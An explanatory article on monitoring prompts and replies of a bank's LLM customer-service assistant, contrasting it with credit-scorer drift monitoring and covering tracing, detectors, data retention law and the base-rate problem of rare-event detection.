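# Monitoring prompts for bias, privacy leakage, scope violations and safety problems

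## Classical model monitoring and why prompts do not fit it

Model monitoring means collecting and analysing data from a machine-learning system in use to find out whether it still does its job. It depends on observability, which means collecting enough data from a running system to find out what it is doing and why. Engineers have long monitored ordinary software for crashes, slow responses and error messages. A learned model needs more, because it can keep returning well-formed answers long after they have become wrong. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2025) reports on seven focus groups with 37 practitioners, three of the groups in banking. One team noticed only after a few months that a filter had been discarding a quarter of its data without causing a crash.

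Developers built most monitoring tools for models that take a row of numbers and categories and return a score. Many organisations now also run applications on large language models, which take free text and write a reply. A prompt is the text that a user or program sends to such a model, and the deployer is the organisation that runs the application. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) conclude that the tools for traditional machine learning cover only a small part of the measurement that more advanced systems need. Credit scoring, where banks have monitored models for decades, is a fairly clear example of the part they cover.

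### How a bank monitors a credit scorer

A credit scorecard estimates the probability that a customer will default on a loan, where default usually means missing three payments within twelve months. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes how a scorecard is usually built. The bank groups each attribute of past customers, such as income or number of credit cards, into a few levels, gives each level a score, and converts a customer's total score into a probability. The data used to build the scorecard then becomes the reference dataset, against which the bank compares later applicants.

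The simplest checks concern the inputs, which practitioners call features. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2021) describes a commercial service that checks a model's incoming data in hourly batches for missing or extra columns, wrong data types and empty values. In one case, a lender had trained a loan-approval model on forms that always gave the applicant's age, and later made age optional. The service flagged the missing ages. Checks like these catch a lot of problems. Data integrity faults were the dominant kind of failure in six of the seven focus groups that Leest and colleagues held.

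A row can be complete and still describe a different kind of applicant from those in the reference data. Drift is a change in the distribution of inputs or outputs relative to a reference period. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of monitoring research, distinguishes three forms. In feature drift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes, for example because more young people apply. In prediction drift, the distribution of the model's predictions, P(Ŷ), changes, for example because the model rejects a larger share of applicants. In concept drift, the distribution of actual outcomes for given inputs, P(Y | X), changes, so the same kind of applicant now repays at a different rate. A bank can measure feature and prediction drift on the day they happen. One team in the focus groups expects about 5% of its predictions to be positive, and treats a jump to 20% as a sign that something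 is wrong with the population or the model.

Banks usually measure drift with the population stability index (PSI). The analyst sorts applicants into bins, for instance income bands, and compares each bin's current share p with its share q in the reference data:

PSI = Σ (p − q) ln(p/q)

The sum runs over all bins. A bin contributes zero if its share has not changed and a positive amount otherwise, because (p − q) and ln(p/q) always have the same sign. Suppose three income bands held 50, 30 and 20 per cent of applicants when the bank built its scorecard, and now hold 40, 30 and 30 per cent.

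| Bin | q | p | p − q | ln(p/q) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 0.50 | 0.40 | −0.10 | −0.223 | 0.022 |
| Middle income | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| High income | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.405 | 0.041 |
| Total | 1.00 | 1.00 | | | 0.063 |

By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 means a small change, and anything higher means a substantial one. The bank would do nothing under that rule, although its high-income band has grown by half. In *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth*, Solozobov (2026) gives 0.2 as the usual alarm level in financial services and points out that such thresholds have no known error rates.

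One problem with the rule is that it ignores the number of applicants. In large samples with a fixed reference, the PSI multiplied by the number of applicants roughly follows a chi-squared distribution, with one degree of freedom fewer than there are bins. For three bins, the 5% significance threshold is therefore about 6 divided by the number of applicants. A PSI of 0.063 is borderline evidence of change among 100 applicants (threshold 0.06) and overwhelming evidence among 10,000 (threshold 0.0006). Significance tests do account for sample size, but in large samples they can flag shifts too small to matter. In an example from du Pisanie and colleagues, the share of men moves from 50% to 50.5% between two samples of 100,000 customers. A standard test rejects stability with a p-value of 0.15%, although hardly any banker would care about the shift. The PSI also becomes infinite when a bin is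 empty in one period and occupied in the other, which will matter for text.

None of this shows whether the scorecard is right, which the bank can learn only by waiting. If it accepts 100 customers with an average default probability of 5%, it should see about five defaults over the next twelve months, but it can't compare that figure with the actual total until the twelve months are over. Solozobov calls this wait a blind period and tested how well other signals can substitute for outcomes during it. The experiment used about 590,000 transactions from a public fraud dataset, injected known kinds of drift, and simulated blind periods of 30 to 180 days. A combined drift measure caught the changes in the inputs every time. It missed concept drift when the inputs stayed the same, as any detector working without outcomes would, because the inputs then contain no sign of the change. Nigenda and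 colleagues give an example from lending. As mortgage rates fell from late 2018, the same income could support a larger loan, and a model from the earlier period rejected too many people. Their service detected the problem by comparing predictions with actual results.

Some outcomes are never observed. For example, a lender does not learn whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Two of the teams that Leest and colleagues interviewed work around this by setting aside a small group for whom the model makes predictions that nobody acts on. Others said that regulation or business risk ruled this out.

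A fault can also affect one segment and leave the overall average almost unchanged, so four of the seven focus groups split their figures by segments such as country or type of customer. Nigenda and colleagues apply the same idea to fairness, with alerts when a gap between groups, for example in loan approvals, exceeds a set limit.

### One prompt to the bank's assistant

Suppose the same bank runs a customer-service assistant built on a large language model. The system prompt, the deployer's standing instructions to the model, limits the assistant to the bank's own accounts, cards and payments and rules out tax advice. A customer writes: "This is Anna Brandt, account 40718825. My savings earned $900 in interest this year. Can I offset it against the loss on my rental apartment and pay less tax?"

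If prompts to this assistant normally run from 5 to 80 words and replies take one to four seconds, Brandt's exchange is ordinary on every operational measure. Her prompt has 29 words, the reply arrives after two seconds, and the server logs no error. But her prompt sent her name and account number to the model, which an outside company may operate, and probably to a log as well. She also asked for something the bank decided its assistant should not provide. Whether the assistant oversteps depends on its reply, since it would be fine to suggest that she consult a tax adviser.

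*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that out-of-scope advice can breach regulatory boundaries or professional norms even when it is technically accurate, so a bank that measured only accuracy could count a violation as a success. According to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026), few organisations have reliable ways of assessing output quality in production beyond error rates and response times. Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 academic and industry sources in *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* and warn that a system can stay available and return valid responses while its relevance or safety gets worse.

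American bank supervisors also treat the scorecard and the assistant differently. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other agencies, replaced guidance from 2011. It defines a model as a method that turns input data into "quantitative estimates", and it treats outcomes analysis, the comparison of those estimates with real-world results, as part of validation. That suits a scorecard well. In a footnote, the agencies exclude generative AI as too novel and fast-changing and refer banks to their general risk management for suitable controls, so the guidance does not yet give banks a way to monitor an assistant. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from one of the other two agencies, says that the agencies plan to ask for information on how banks use AI.

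### Where the old assumptions fail

A test for missing columns works only on data that has columns, and a prompt has none. Brandt put her account number in the first sentence, but she could have put it in the last, added spaces, or spelled it out in words. Nigenda and colleagues ran into this problem early. They note that tables usually have a fixed number of dimensions while text is often free in form, so they looked for drift in embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, so that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The tool can monitor these numbers as it would columns, but no single number stands for "account number" or "tax". This approach also took extra work to set up, because monitoring anything other than tables required custom analysis code, which only about one customer in three chose to bring.

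Sorting prompts by topic and computing a PSI on the topics would not help the bank much in finding Brandt's prompt. If requests for tax advice doubled from one prompt in a thousand in the reference month to two in a thousand now, the PSI would be about 0.0007, less than a hundredth of the level at which anyone would investigate. If nobody asked about tax in the reference month, a single such prompt now would make the PSI infinite.

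Choosing a reference month is difficult. A scorecard comes with its own development data, which can serve as the baseline. A bank that rents a language model from a supplier often has no access to the training text, which would in any case be a poor guide to what bank customers ask. The bank could use the assistant's first month of traffic instead, but if customers were already sending account numbers and tax questions, the bank would be defining those as normal. The baseline also goes out of date whenever the bank adds a feature or the supplier changes the model. Participants in workshops held by Rao and colleagues named rapid vendor releases as one obstacle to monitoring.

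The difference is sharper for outcomes. Missed payments appear in the bank's records whether or not anyone monitors the scorecard. No such event follows a tax question, however long the bank waits. Brandt might act on bad advice, pay a penalty two years later and never connect it with the assistant, or she might ignore the advice. To get a label, the bank needs either a person to read the exchange and decide, or an LLM judge, which is a language model asked to decide whether a text breaks a written criterion. Either way, each label costs money and may be wrong, so the bank is measuring its assistant against an estimate of the truth.

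Classical tools also rely on the bank being allowed to keep the inputs. Amazon's service first saves requests and responses to storage, and everything else it does depends on that. Credit data is also sensitive, but the bank knows which column holds the account number and can drop or encrypt it. In free text, personal details can appear anywhere, and they are common. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages from ChatGPT histories donated by paid volunteers in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), also based on users' own conversations, reports some personal data in 35% of conversations and 22% of turns. These rates are for a general chatbot and may not apply to a bank's assistant, where people have less reason to discuss their health and more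 reason to type an account number.

Deleting users' explicit statements about themselves does not make such logs anonymous. Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which users stated their demographics, then asked a language model to guess country, gender and age bracket from the rest. On F1, a measure of classification accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Place names may have helped with country, because the paper's introduction describes removing named entities too, but its methods section mentions entity recognition only for counting disclosures. The model also misclassified half of the women as men. A stored log can therefore expose some users and lead to false profiles of others, and a bank that keeps every prompt to check for privacy leakage is making another copy of the data it is worried about. Rao and colleagues list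 this among the barriers to monitoring.

Errors are also harder to define for a prompt than for a classical model. The bank's modelling team has to define "default", but a computer can then apply that definition to the payment records automatically. "Tax advice" is harder to define. Telling Brandt where to find her annual interest statement might count, and so might telling her that interest is generally taxable. The bank has to write down what counts before any tool or reviewer can apply the definition consistently, and a tax-preparation company would write a different definition for the same prompt. Rao and colleagues report that this dependence on the use case gets in the way of standard monitoring tools.

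The difference from classical practice here is one of degree. In five of the seven focus groups, teams relied on people's unwritten sense of whether an output looked right. One participant said, "Our colleagues are our monitoring tool." A team with a credit scorer can also rely on such judgment for a while, because repayment data will eventually correct it.

### Four kinds of problem, and how to score a detector

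A detector is any rule or model that reads text or usage data and flags a possible problem. The data it must read depends on where the problem lies. Some problems are visible in a single prompt or reply, some arise in the log, and some are usage patterns that are visible only across many prompts, sessions or accounts.

| Problem | Definition | Where it lies |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy leakage | Personal or confidential information reaches a model, reply, log or person that should not have it | Prompt, reply or log; also the pattern of use, when a long history reveals what no single message states |
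| Scope violation | A request or reply falls outside the purpose the deployer set for the application | Prompt or reply |
| Safety problem | A request for harmful help, a harmful reply, a sign that the user is in danger, or text meant to hijack the model's instructions | Prompt or reply; also the pattern of use, when someone spreads a harmful task over many requests |
| Bias | Prejudiced content, or unjustified differences in how a system treats groups of people | Prompt or reply for content; pattern of use for differences in treatment |

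Brandt's prompt belongs in the first two rows. If the assistant answered her with another customer's balance, that would also be privacy leakage, this time in the reply. Bias in treatment is the hardest of the four to find from a single exchange. If the assistant refused more often when customers wrote in imperfect English, each refusal might look reasonable, and the bank would find the difference only by comparing many exchanges.

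Three measures describe how well a detector works. Recall is the share of real problems that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged prompts that really have the problem. The false positive rate is the share of harmless prompts that it flags. If 20 of 1,000 prompts contain an account number and a detector flags 25 prompts, 15 of them correctly, its recall is 15 out of 20, or 75%, and its precision is 15 out of 25, or 60%. It has wrongly flagged 10 of the 980 harmless prompts, so its false positive rate is only about 1%, even though four in ten of its alarms are false.

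## What a prompt monitor records and where its checks run

Tools that monitor applications built on language models store a trace, which is the record of every step taken to answer one request. Unlike a credit scorer, which turns one row of data into one score, such an application may search documents, run other software and call the model several times before it answers. The tools record every step because any of them can go wrong.

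Most public information about these tools comes from specifications and product documentation, which describe what a tool can do but not how well it works. In the review by Naveed and colleagues, 78 sources present a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 offer no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and only nine evaluate monitoring in production. The vendor Coralogix, for example, cites use by over 4,000 teams, but a bank couldn't use that figure to estimate how many account numbers the product would miss.

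### The trace of Brandt's request

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for the data that software emits about its own operation. An OpenTelemetry trace consists of spans. Each span records one operation and how long it took, and carries named fields called attributes. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* standardizes the names of these fields for model calls, document searches and tool calls, so that different products can read the same trace.

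Suppose the bank's assistant handles Anna Brandt's tax question as follows. The application searches the bank's help articles and finds one on annual interest statements. It sends the model the system prompt, Brandt's message and the article. The model requests a tool called get_annual_interest, and the application runs it with her account number and gets back $900. The application then calls the model a second time with that result included, and the model replies that she can deduct the rental loss from her interest. An LLM judge compares the reply with the bank's rule against tax advice and fails it.

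| Step | Fields in an ordinary trace | Fields only if the bank opts in |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | None | `gen_ai.system_instructions`: the bank's rules |
| User message | `gen_ai.conversation.id`, `gen_ai.usage.input_tokens`: which conversation, how much text | `gen_ai.input.messages`: Brandt's words |
| Retrieved documents | `gen_ai.data_source.id`: which collection | `gen_ai.retrieval.query.text`, `gen_ai.retrieval.documents`: the search text and the articles found |
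| Tool call | `gen_ai.tool.name`: get_annual_interest | `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments`, `gen_ai.tool.call.result`: her account number and the $900 |
| Reply | `gen_ai.response.model`, `gen_ai.usage.output_tokens`: which model answered, at what length | `gen_ai.output.messages`: the tax advice |
| Detector score | `gen_ai.evaluation.name`, `gen_ai.evaluation.score.value`, `gen_ai.evaluation.score.label`, `gen_ai.evaluation.explanation` | None |

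By default, the bank would see that a request took two seconds, used a tool and failed a check, but not what Brandt asked or what the assistant told her. OpenTelemetry's reasons for this default are that instructions and messages are sensitive and often large. The default limits only what is stored, so a detector inside the application can still read each message as it passes through and store nothing but a score.

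Once the bank opts in, the account number appears in several places. The input field holds the whole chat history sent to the model, so Brandt's message appears in both model calls. The number also appears in the tool's arguments and perhaps in the search text. If the application resends the full history with every new message and makes one model call each time, a conversation with ten customer messages stores the first one ten times. It produces 55 copies of customer messages in total, and the bank has to find all of them to delete that customer's data.

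OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for Generative AI events* defines the event that holds the judge's verdict, `gen_ai.evaluation.result`. The event has a text label as well as a number because a score of 1 can mean a pass in one product and a failure in another. Its free-text explanation is a recommended field and isn't covered by the opt-in rule for messages. If the judge writes that "Anna Brandt asked about her rental loss", her name enters a trace that supposedly contains no message content, so the bank has to filter the explanations too.

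The event is meant for evaluations of a model's output, so it has no obvious place for a check on Brandt's prompt before the model answers. Such a check may be a guardrail, a detector that can block or change a prompt or reply before it goes through. NVIDIA's *Capturing Prompt and Response Content*, part of the NeMo Guardrails library's documentation, notes that no OpenTelemetry convention covers the library's guardrail fields, so the library uses its own names. Microsoft has also built its own way to record guardrail checks, making each one a child of the model or tool call it protects.

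The conventions are still changing. According to the database vendor Greptime (2026), the evaluation event was added in version 1.38 and the document-search span in version 1.40. OpenTelemetry moved the generative AI conventions into their own repository in June 2026, and the repository had no official release by August 21, as Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* for the vendor TrueFoundry. On December 4 the developer Holloran (2026), in *Tracing LLM Calls with OpenTelemetry*, found everything in it still marked "Development" and advised readers to pin their software versions. Pinning helps because field names can change. The text from before the move calls the number of tokens written to a cache `gen_ai.usage.cache_creation.input_tokens`, but Holloran's code calls it `gen_ai.usage.cache_write.input_tokens`, so a dashboard that still looked for the old name would show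 nothing.

### Six stages, from the definition to the response

Naveed and colleagues divide monitoring into six stages. The table applies them to the bank's two systems.

| Stage | Credit scorer | Customer-service assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Define | Choose features, a reference dataset and drift limits | Write down what counts as tax advice; choose detectors and score limits |
| Observe | Save each row of inputs and each score | Capture traces; intercept messages and replies on their way |
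| Detect | Compare distributions; check columns against rules | Run pattern rules, classifiers, embedding comparisons and LLM judges on text |
| Notify | Send an alert when a drift measure passes its limit | Send an alert when the share of flagged messages passes its limit, or for one severe case |
| Analyse | Split results by segment; find the features behind a change | Read traces; ask people to label exchanges |
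| Respond | Retrain or recalibrate the model | Block or mask text; edit the system prompt, documents or tools |

People write most of the definitions by hand for both kinds of system. They can start from the reference dataset for the credit scorer, but the bank has to define tax advice itself.

At the observation stage, software can intercept requests and replies without human involvement, but setting up traces usually takes some work. OpenTelemetry encourages developers to add spans for tools that their own code runs when automatic instrumentation doesn't cover them. If the bank's developers forget to add a span for get_annual_interest, the trace will show at most that the model requested the tool, with no record of the tool running.

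Detection has changed more than any other part of monitoring practice. The sources in the review mostly describe distribution comparisons, statistical tests and rules for traditional models, but emphasise LLM judges for generative AI. Checks of a number against a limit remain common for both, and such a check is enough to trigger an alert. Alerts about prompts carry a new risk, because an alert that quotes the offending prompt copies any personal data in it into an email or chat channel.

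Analysis is still largely manual or only partly automated. Reviewers of generative systems tend to read logs and label outputs, which suits a case like Brandt's. If the help article contained the tax advice, the trace would lead the reviewer there, and changing the model would not fix the problem. To find unequal treatment, the bank would need to investigate by subgroup, which the review associates more with traditional models. No source in the review covers the whole production system, from data preparation to business outcomes, and only eight cover four of its five layers.

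Automated retraining is a more prominent response to problems in traditional systems, while guardrails that block or mask text are found mostly in generative AI. A bank that rents its model usually can't retrain it, but it can rewrite the system prompt, remove a misleading article or limit what a tool returns.

### How a detector turns text into a number

The simplest detector is a pattern rule, which searches for a fixed form of text. To find account numbers, the bank might look for exactly eight digits in a row. In Brandt's message, this rule finds 40718825 and returns a count of 1, ignoring the 900 in "$900" because it is too short. A rule like this is fast and gives the same answer every time, and an auditor can see why it fired. But it misses "4071 8825" and wrongly matches a date written as 20261205.

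A trained classifier learns from labelled examples instead. A developer collects texts that people have marked as, say, insulting or harmless. Software converts each text into a list of numbers x, and training adjusts the weights w and a constant b until the sum z = w·x + b tends to be high for insulting texts and low for harmless ones. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), then turns z into a score between 0 and 1. A sum of 1.4 gives a score of 0.80, and a bank with a limit of 0.7 would flag the text. The bank can't assume that 80% of messages with this score are insulting unless it has checked scores against labelled messages from its own customers, who may write differently from the people who wrote the training texts.

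Embedding comparison needs examples but no training by the bank. The bank writes, for instance, fifty typical tax questions and stores their embeddings. When Brandt's message arrives, the detector computes its embedding and measures the cosine similarity to each stored one:

cos(a, b) = a·b / (|a| |b|)

Embeddings usually contain hundreds of numbers or more, but this example uses two. Let Brandt's message be (0.6, 0.8), a stored tax question (0.8, 0.6) and a question about a lost card (1, 0). Each vector has length 1, so the denominator is 1. The message's similarity to the tax question is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.96, and its similarity to the card question is 0.6. The detector returns the highest similarity to any stored tax question. This score measures subject matter, so "Where can I download my tax certificate?" might score as high as Brandt's question, even though the bank wants its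 assistant to answer the certificate question.

In principle, an LLM judge can apply that distinction. The bank writes a criterion, for example that a reply may point the customer to a document or an adviser but is a violation if it tells them how to treat an item on a tax return. The application sends the criterion, Brandt's message and the reply to the judge, and asks for a label and a short explanation in a fixed format. A program reads the label and stores 1 for a violation or 0 for a pass. The judge is usually the slowest and most expensive of these detectors. It may label the same text differently each time, and a user can write text intended to change the label.

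LangKit, released by the startup WhyLabs in June 2023, was an early toolkit for bringing such metrics into ordinary monitoring (SiliconANGLE, *WhyLabs releases open-source LangKit toolkit for monitoring large language models*, 2023). WhyLabs' *LLM Monitoring Features* describes pattern rules for card and telephone numbers, classifiers for toxicity and prompt injection (text meant to hijack the model's instructions), and embedding comparisons with known attacks. It also covers simple measures such as word count and reading grade, and uses the similarity between a prompt and its reply as a sign of relevance. According to VentureBeat's launch report, the plan was to extract such metrics, set a baseline and monitor them over time.

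Each detector adds a column to a table. The row for Brandt's exchange might contain one account-number match, a toxicity score of 0.02, a tax similarity of 0.96 and one scope violation. After a few thousand rows, the bank can again use methods from credit scoring, such as charting the hourly share of messages with an account number or computing a population stability index on the similarity scores. But an average can hide a single toxic reply. If 999 replies have a toxicity score of 0.02 and one has 0.95, the average is 0.021, and nobody looking at the chart would notice. A count of scores above the limit, with a link to each trace, is more useful.

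LangKit is now mainly of historical interest. WhyLabs made its commercial platform open source on January 23, 2025 and kept the hosted version available to existing customers only until March 9. According to Cankurt's software directory entry *WhyLabs*, updated in April 2026, Apple bought the company in January 2025 and LangKit is still available. The bank would have plenty of alternatives, since Naveed and colleagues list 60 monitoring tools, including 22 open-source ones and 24 subscription services.

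### Checks before the reply and checks afterwards

The same detector can run before the model receives a prompt, before the customer receives the reply, or later.

| Where the check runs | Delay for the customer | Cost | What it can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the prompt, before the model call | The full time of the check | One check per prompt | An account number reaching the model's supplier; an attack reaching the model |
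| On the reply, before delivery | The time of the check, plus any wait for the full reply | One check per reply | Tax advice or another customer's balance reaching the customer |
| After delivery, on all traffic | None | One check per exchange, at any convenient time | Repetition; further harm, if the bank contacts the customer in time |
| After delivery, on a sample | None | In proportion to the sample | Repetition of problems common enough to appear in the sample |

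Published documentation gives little basis for comparing delays, so these figures are only illustrative. Suppose a pattern rule takes 1 millisecond, a classifier 50 and an LLM judge 800. Running all three one after another on Brandt's prompt before the model call would lengthen a two-second wait to about 2.85 seconds. If the bank instead started the judge and the model at the same time, the judge would finish first and add no delay. The application could still withhold the reply, but the supplier would already have the account number. It therefore makes sense to run the fast pattern rule before the model call and the judge during it.

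Brandt's prompt alone doesn't show whether the assistant will overstep, so the bank also needs to check the reply. That check conflicts with streaming, in which the application shows a reply piece by piece as the model produces it. Holloran argues that users feel the time until the first piece arrives, which a measure of total duration hides. If the first words normally appear after 0.4 seconds, checking the complete reply before showing it delays them to 2.8 seconds. Checking each piece as it arrives is quicker, but the customer may have read "Yes, you can deduct" before the check has enough text to flag the reply.

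Checking more text costs more, because language-model suppliers usually charge by the token, a unit of text that is often a word or part of one. If the bank handles 50,000 exchanges a day and the judge reads 1,000 tokens for each, it reads 50 million tokens a day. A random 5% sample cuts that to 2.5 million but leaves about 95% of the violations unread. The bank could instead use the embedding comparison to send the judge only messages that resemble a tax question. If one message in ten qualifies, the judge reads 5 million tokens and probably catches far more violations than it would with the random sample, but it can't catch any that the comparison misses.

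*AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (Sisodia, 2026) compared five recent research projects and found no framework for dividing a computing budget among types of monitoring. A bank can at least measure what its own checks cost. With tracing on, NVIDIA's newer engine records a span for every model call, including those made by the guardrails. But Holloran points out that OpenAI's count of input tokens includes text read from a cache and Anthropic's does not, so a bank with an assistant from one company and a judge from the other could get their relative cost badly wrong unless it corrects the counts first.

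To count the violations that reached customers, the bank has to read the span for the whole request, not the span for the model call. When NVIDIA's guardrails library blocks a reply and content capture is on, the model span holds the original tax advice, while the request span holds the refusal that the customer received. Counting from model spans would therefore include advice that no customer saw. It can also miss text that a customer did receive. If Brandt closes the window halfway through a streamed reply, the request span holds the part she received, but the model span holds no output.

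Sampling raises a similar problem. Holloran explains that the application often decides whether to keep a trace when the request starts, using details such as the model's name. No detector has checked the reply by then, so an application that keeps one trace in twenty will discard most of the violations. The bank can avoid this by holding every trace until the checks have finished and then deciding which to keep, but this means storing all the text for at least a short time.

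### What the bank may keep, and for how long

The bank needs to store exchanges so that reviewers can read them and new detectors can be tested on past prompts, but every stored prompt is also personal data that could leak. OpenTelemetry offers three settings for recording content. The default records none. The second writes content directly into the trace, which the project considers best suited to cases such as testing before release. The third stores content separately and leaves only a reference in the trace, and OpenTelemetry recommends it for production systems with sensitive data or a lot of traffic.

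With the separate store, the bank can give engineers access to timings and scores while letting only a few reviewers open the text. The bank could also delete the text after, say, 30 days and keep the scores for two years. Wang advises deciding on access, retention, where the data may go and what to filter out before turning content capture on. The application can also remove personal details before storage, though how reliably it can do this is a separate question.

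One switch may not turn capture off everywhere. Holloran describes `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_CONTENT`, but NVIDIA's newer engine reads `OTEL_INSTRUMENTATION_GENAI_CAPTURE_MESSAGE_CONTENT`. If the bank set only the first, a configuration file that enables capture in NVIDIA's library would still take effect. NVIDIA's older engine ignores both switches and follows only the configuration file. OpenTelemetry also specifies that a function for uploading content to a separate store should work independently of the capture switches, and should run even for requests whose traces the application discards. The bank therefore has to check what arrives in each store.

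If the bank serves customers in the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to these logs. Article 5 limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose (data minimisation) and allows the bank to keep it in identifiable form only as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation). It doesn't set a number of days. What the bank needs to keep depends on the detector. It can chart how often customers type account numbers from a count alone and discard the text at once, but someone has to read the reply to find out whether the assistant gave tax advice. Even then, the bank could more easily justify keeping flagged exchanges until it has dealt with them than keeping everything indefinitely.

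If the bank kept only flagged exchanges, it would never learn what its detectors miss. Keeping a small random sample of the rest for a short period is a reasonable compromise. Customers such as Brandt can ask for a copy of their retained data under Article 15 of the GDPR and, in many circumstances, for its deletion under Article 17. The GDPR still applies if the log replaces her name with a code that the bank can link to her.

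The EU AI Act, by contrast, requires logging, but only for systems that it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically, and Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep the logs as part of the records that financial services law already requires. The high-risk list includes AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, but generally not a customer-service assistant, unless the bank also uses it for a listed purpose such as judging loan applicants. Even for high-risk systems, Article 12 does not expressly require the full text of every prompt, so a record of events and detector scores might be enough in some cases.

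These duties are not yet in force. They were due to apply to credit scoring from August 2, 2026, but an amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, *National Law Review*, July 2026). The rules will now apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. The GDPR's limits already apply, so the bank can't cite the AI Act as a reason to keep every message its assistant receives.

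## The statistics of finding rare problems

Most prompts to a bank's assistant are harmless, so even a detector with a low error rate can raise mostly false alarms. The small percentage of harmless prompts it flags may outnumber all the real problems. The share of alarms that are false depends on the detector's recall, its false positive rate and the base rate, which is the share of prompts that have the problem.

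### Why most flags are false

Suppose the assistant receives a million prompts a day and one in a thousand asks for tax advice, as Anna Brandt's did. The 0.1% rate is an assumption, since measured rates differ widely between problems. That makes 1,000 tax questions and 999,000 other prompts. A detector with 95% recall flags 950 of the tax questions. If its false positive rate is 1%, it also flags 9,990 of the other prompts, so its precision is 950 out of 10,940, or about 9%. At a minute per flag, reviewers would need 182 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 23 people. A bank with 50,000 prompts a day would need a twentieth of the staff, but the detector's precision would be the same.

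Better recall hardly improves precision. If the detector caught all 1,000 tax questions, precision would rise only from 8.7% to 9.1%, whereas halving the false positive rate would raise it to 16%. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, did a similar calculation for software that detects computer break-ins. He considered a site with a million log records a day, 20 of them left by intruders. Even a detector that caught every intrusion would need a false positive rate of about 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. He expected security staff to start ignoring the alarms if the rate were higher.

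The odds that a flag is correct equal the odds of a problem before the check, here 1 to 999, multiplied by recall divided by the false positive rate. A detector that finds fewer problems can therefore have a larger share of correct flags if its false positive rate is low enough. In *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that look for made-up citations, only 4.0% of GPT-5.1's flags would be correct if 2% of citations were made up. Gemini 2.5 Flash found fewer of the fakes, but 9.3% of its flags would be correct because it raised far fewer false alarms.

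Published test results often hide the problem, because the tests contain a far higher share of bad examples than real traffic does. If half the test prompts were tax questions, the bank's detector would have a precision of 99%. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of detectors for AI agents that an attacker has taken over. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied that share. One detector they tested themselves ranked a random attack above a random harmless session 88% of the time. Its precision was 7.6% at a base rate of 2%, and would be 0.4% at the bank's 0.1%. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can predict unethical actions, adjusts precision to a more realistic base rate of 8%, but that is still 80 times the bank's.

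The false positive rate also depends on the kind of harmless prompt. The same detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of harmless sessions that were hard to tell from attacks. At a 2% base rate, its precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7%, depending on the mix of harmless sessions. For the bank, "Where can I download my tax certificate?" is one of these hard cases, and customers probably ask it more often when tax returns are due. A false positive rate measured on a supplier's test set, or even on the bank's own traffic in July, may therefore be wrong in spring.

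### Adding a second detector

The bank could send the 10,940 flagged prompts to a second detector, perhaps an LLM judge, and keep only those that it also flags. Production safety systems also run detectors in stages. Suppose the judge has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 2%.

| | Tax questions | Other prompts | Share that are tax questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All prompts | 1,000 | 999,000 | 0.1% |
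| First detector flags | 950 | 9,990 | 9% |
| Both detectors flag | 855 | 200 | 81% |

Two or three people could now review all the flags, and the judge reads only about 1% of the traffic. But overall recall falls to 0.95 × 0.90, or 85.5%, so the bank misses 145 tax questions a day, up from 50. It could catch some of these by lowering the first detector's threshold, but that would cause more false alarms. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) describes a way to set a monitor's threshold so that the share of missed problems stays below a chosen level, and reports high false alarm rates when that level is low.

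The 81% depends on the two detectors making their mistakes independently. In other words, the judge must wrongly flag only 2% of the harmless prompts that the first detector has already wrongly flagged. That seems optimistic, because a question about a tax certificate is difficult for both. If ρ is the correlation between the two detectors' flags on harmless prompts, and f₁ and f₂ are their false positive rates, the combined rate is:

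f₁f₂ + ρ √(f₁(1 − f₁) f₂(1 − f₂))

The same formula gives combined recall if the two recalls replace f₁ and f₂ and the correlation is calculated over real problems. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes this dependence for medical tests done in sequence. When a diagnosis requires two positive results, a positive correlation raises recall but also produces more false positives. The table applies the same correlation to both kinds of prompt.

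| Correlation | Real problems flagged | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 855 | 200 | 81% |
| 0.1 | 862 | 1,591 | 35% |
| 0.4 | 881 | 5,766 | 13% |

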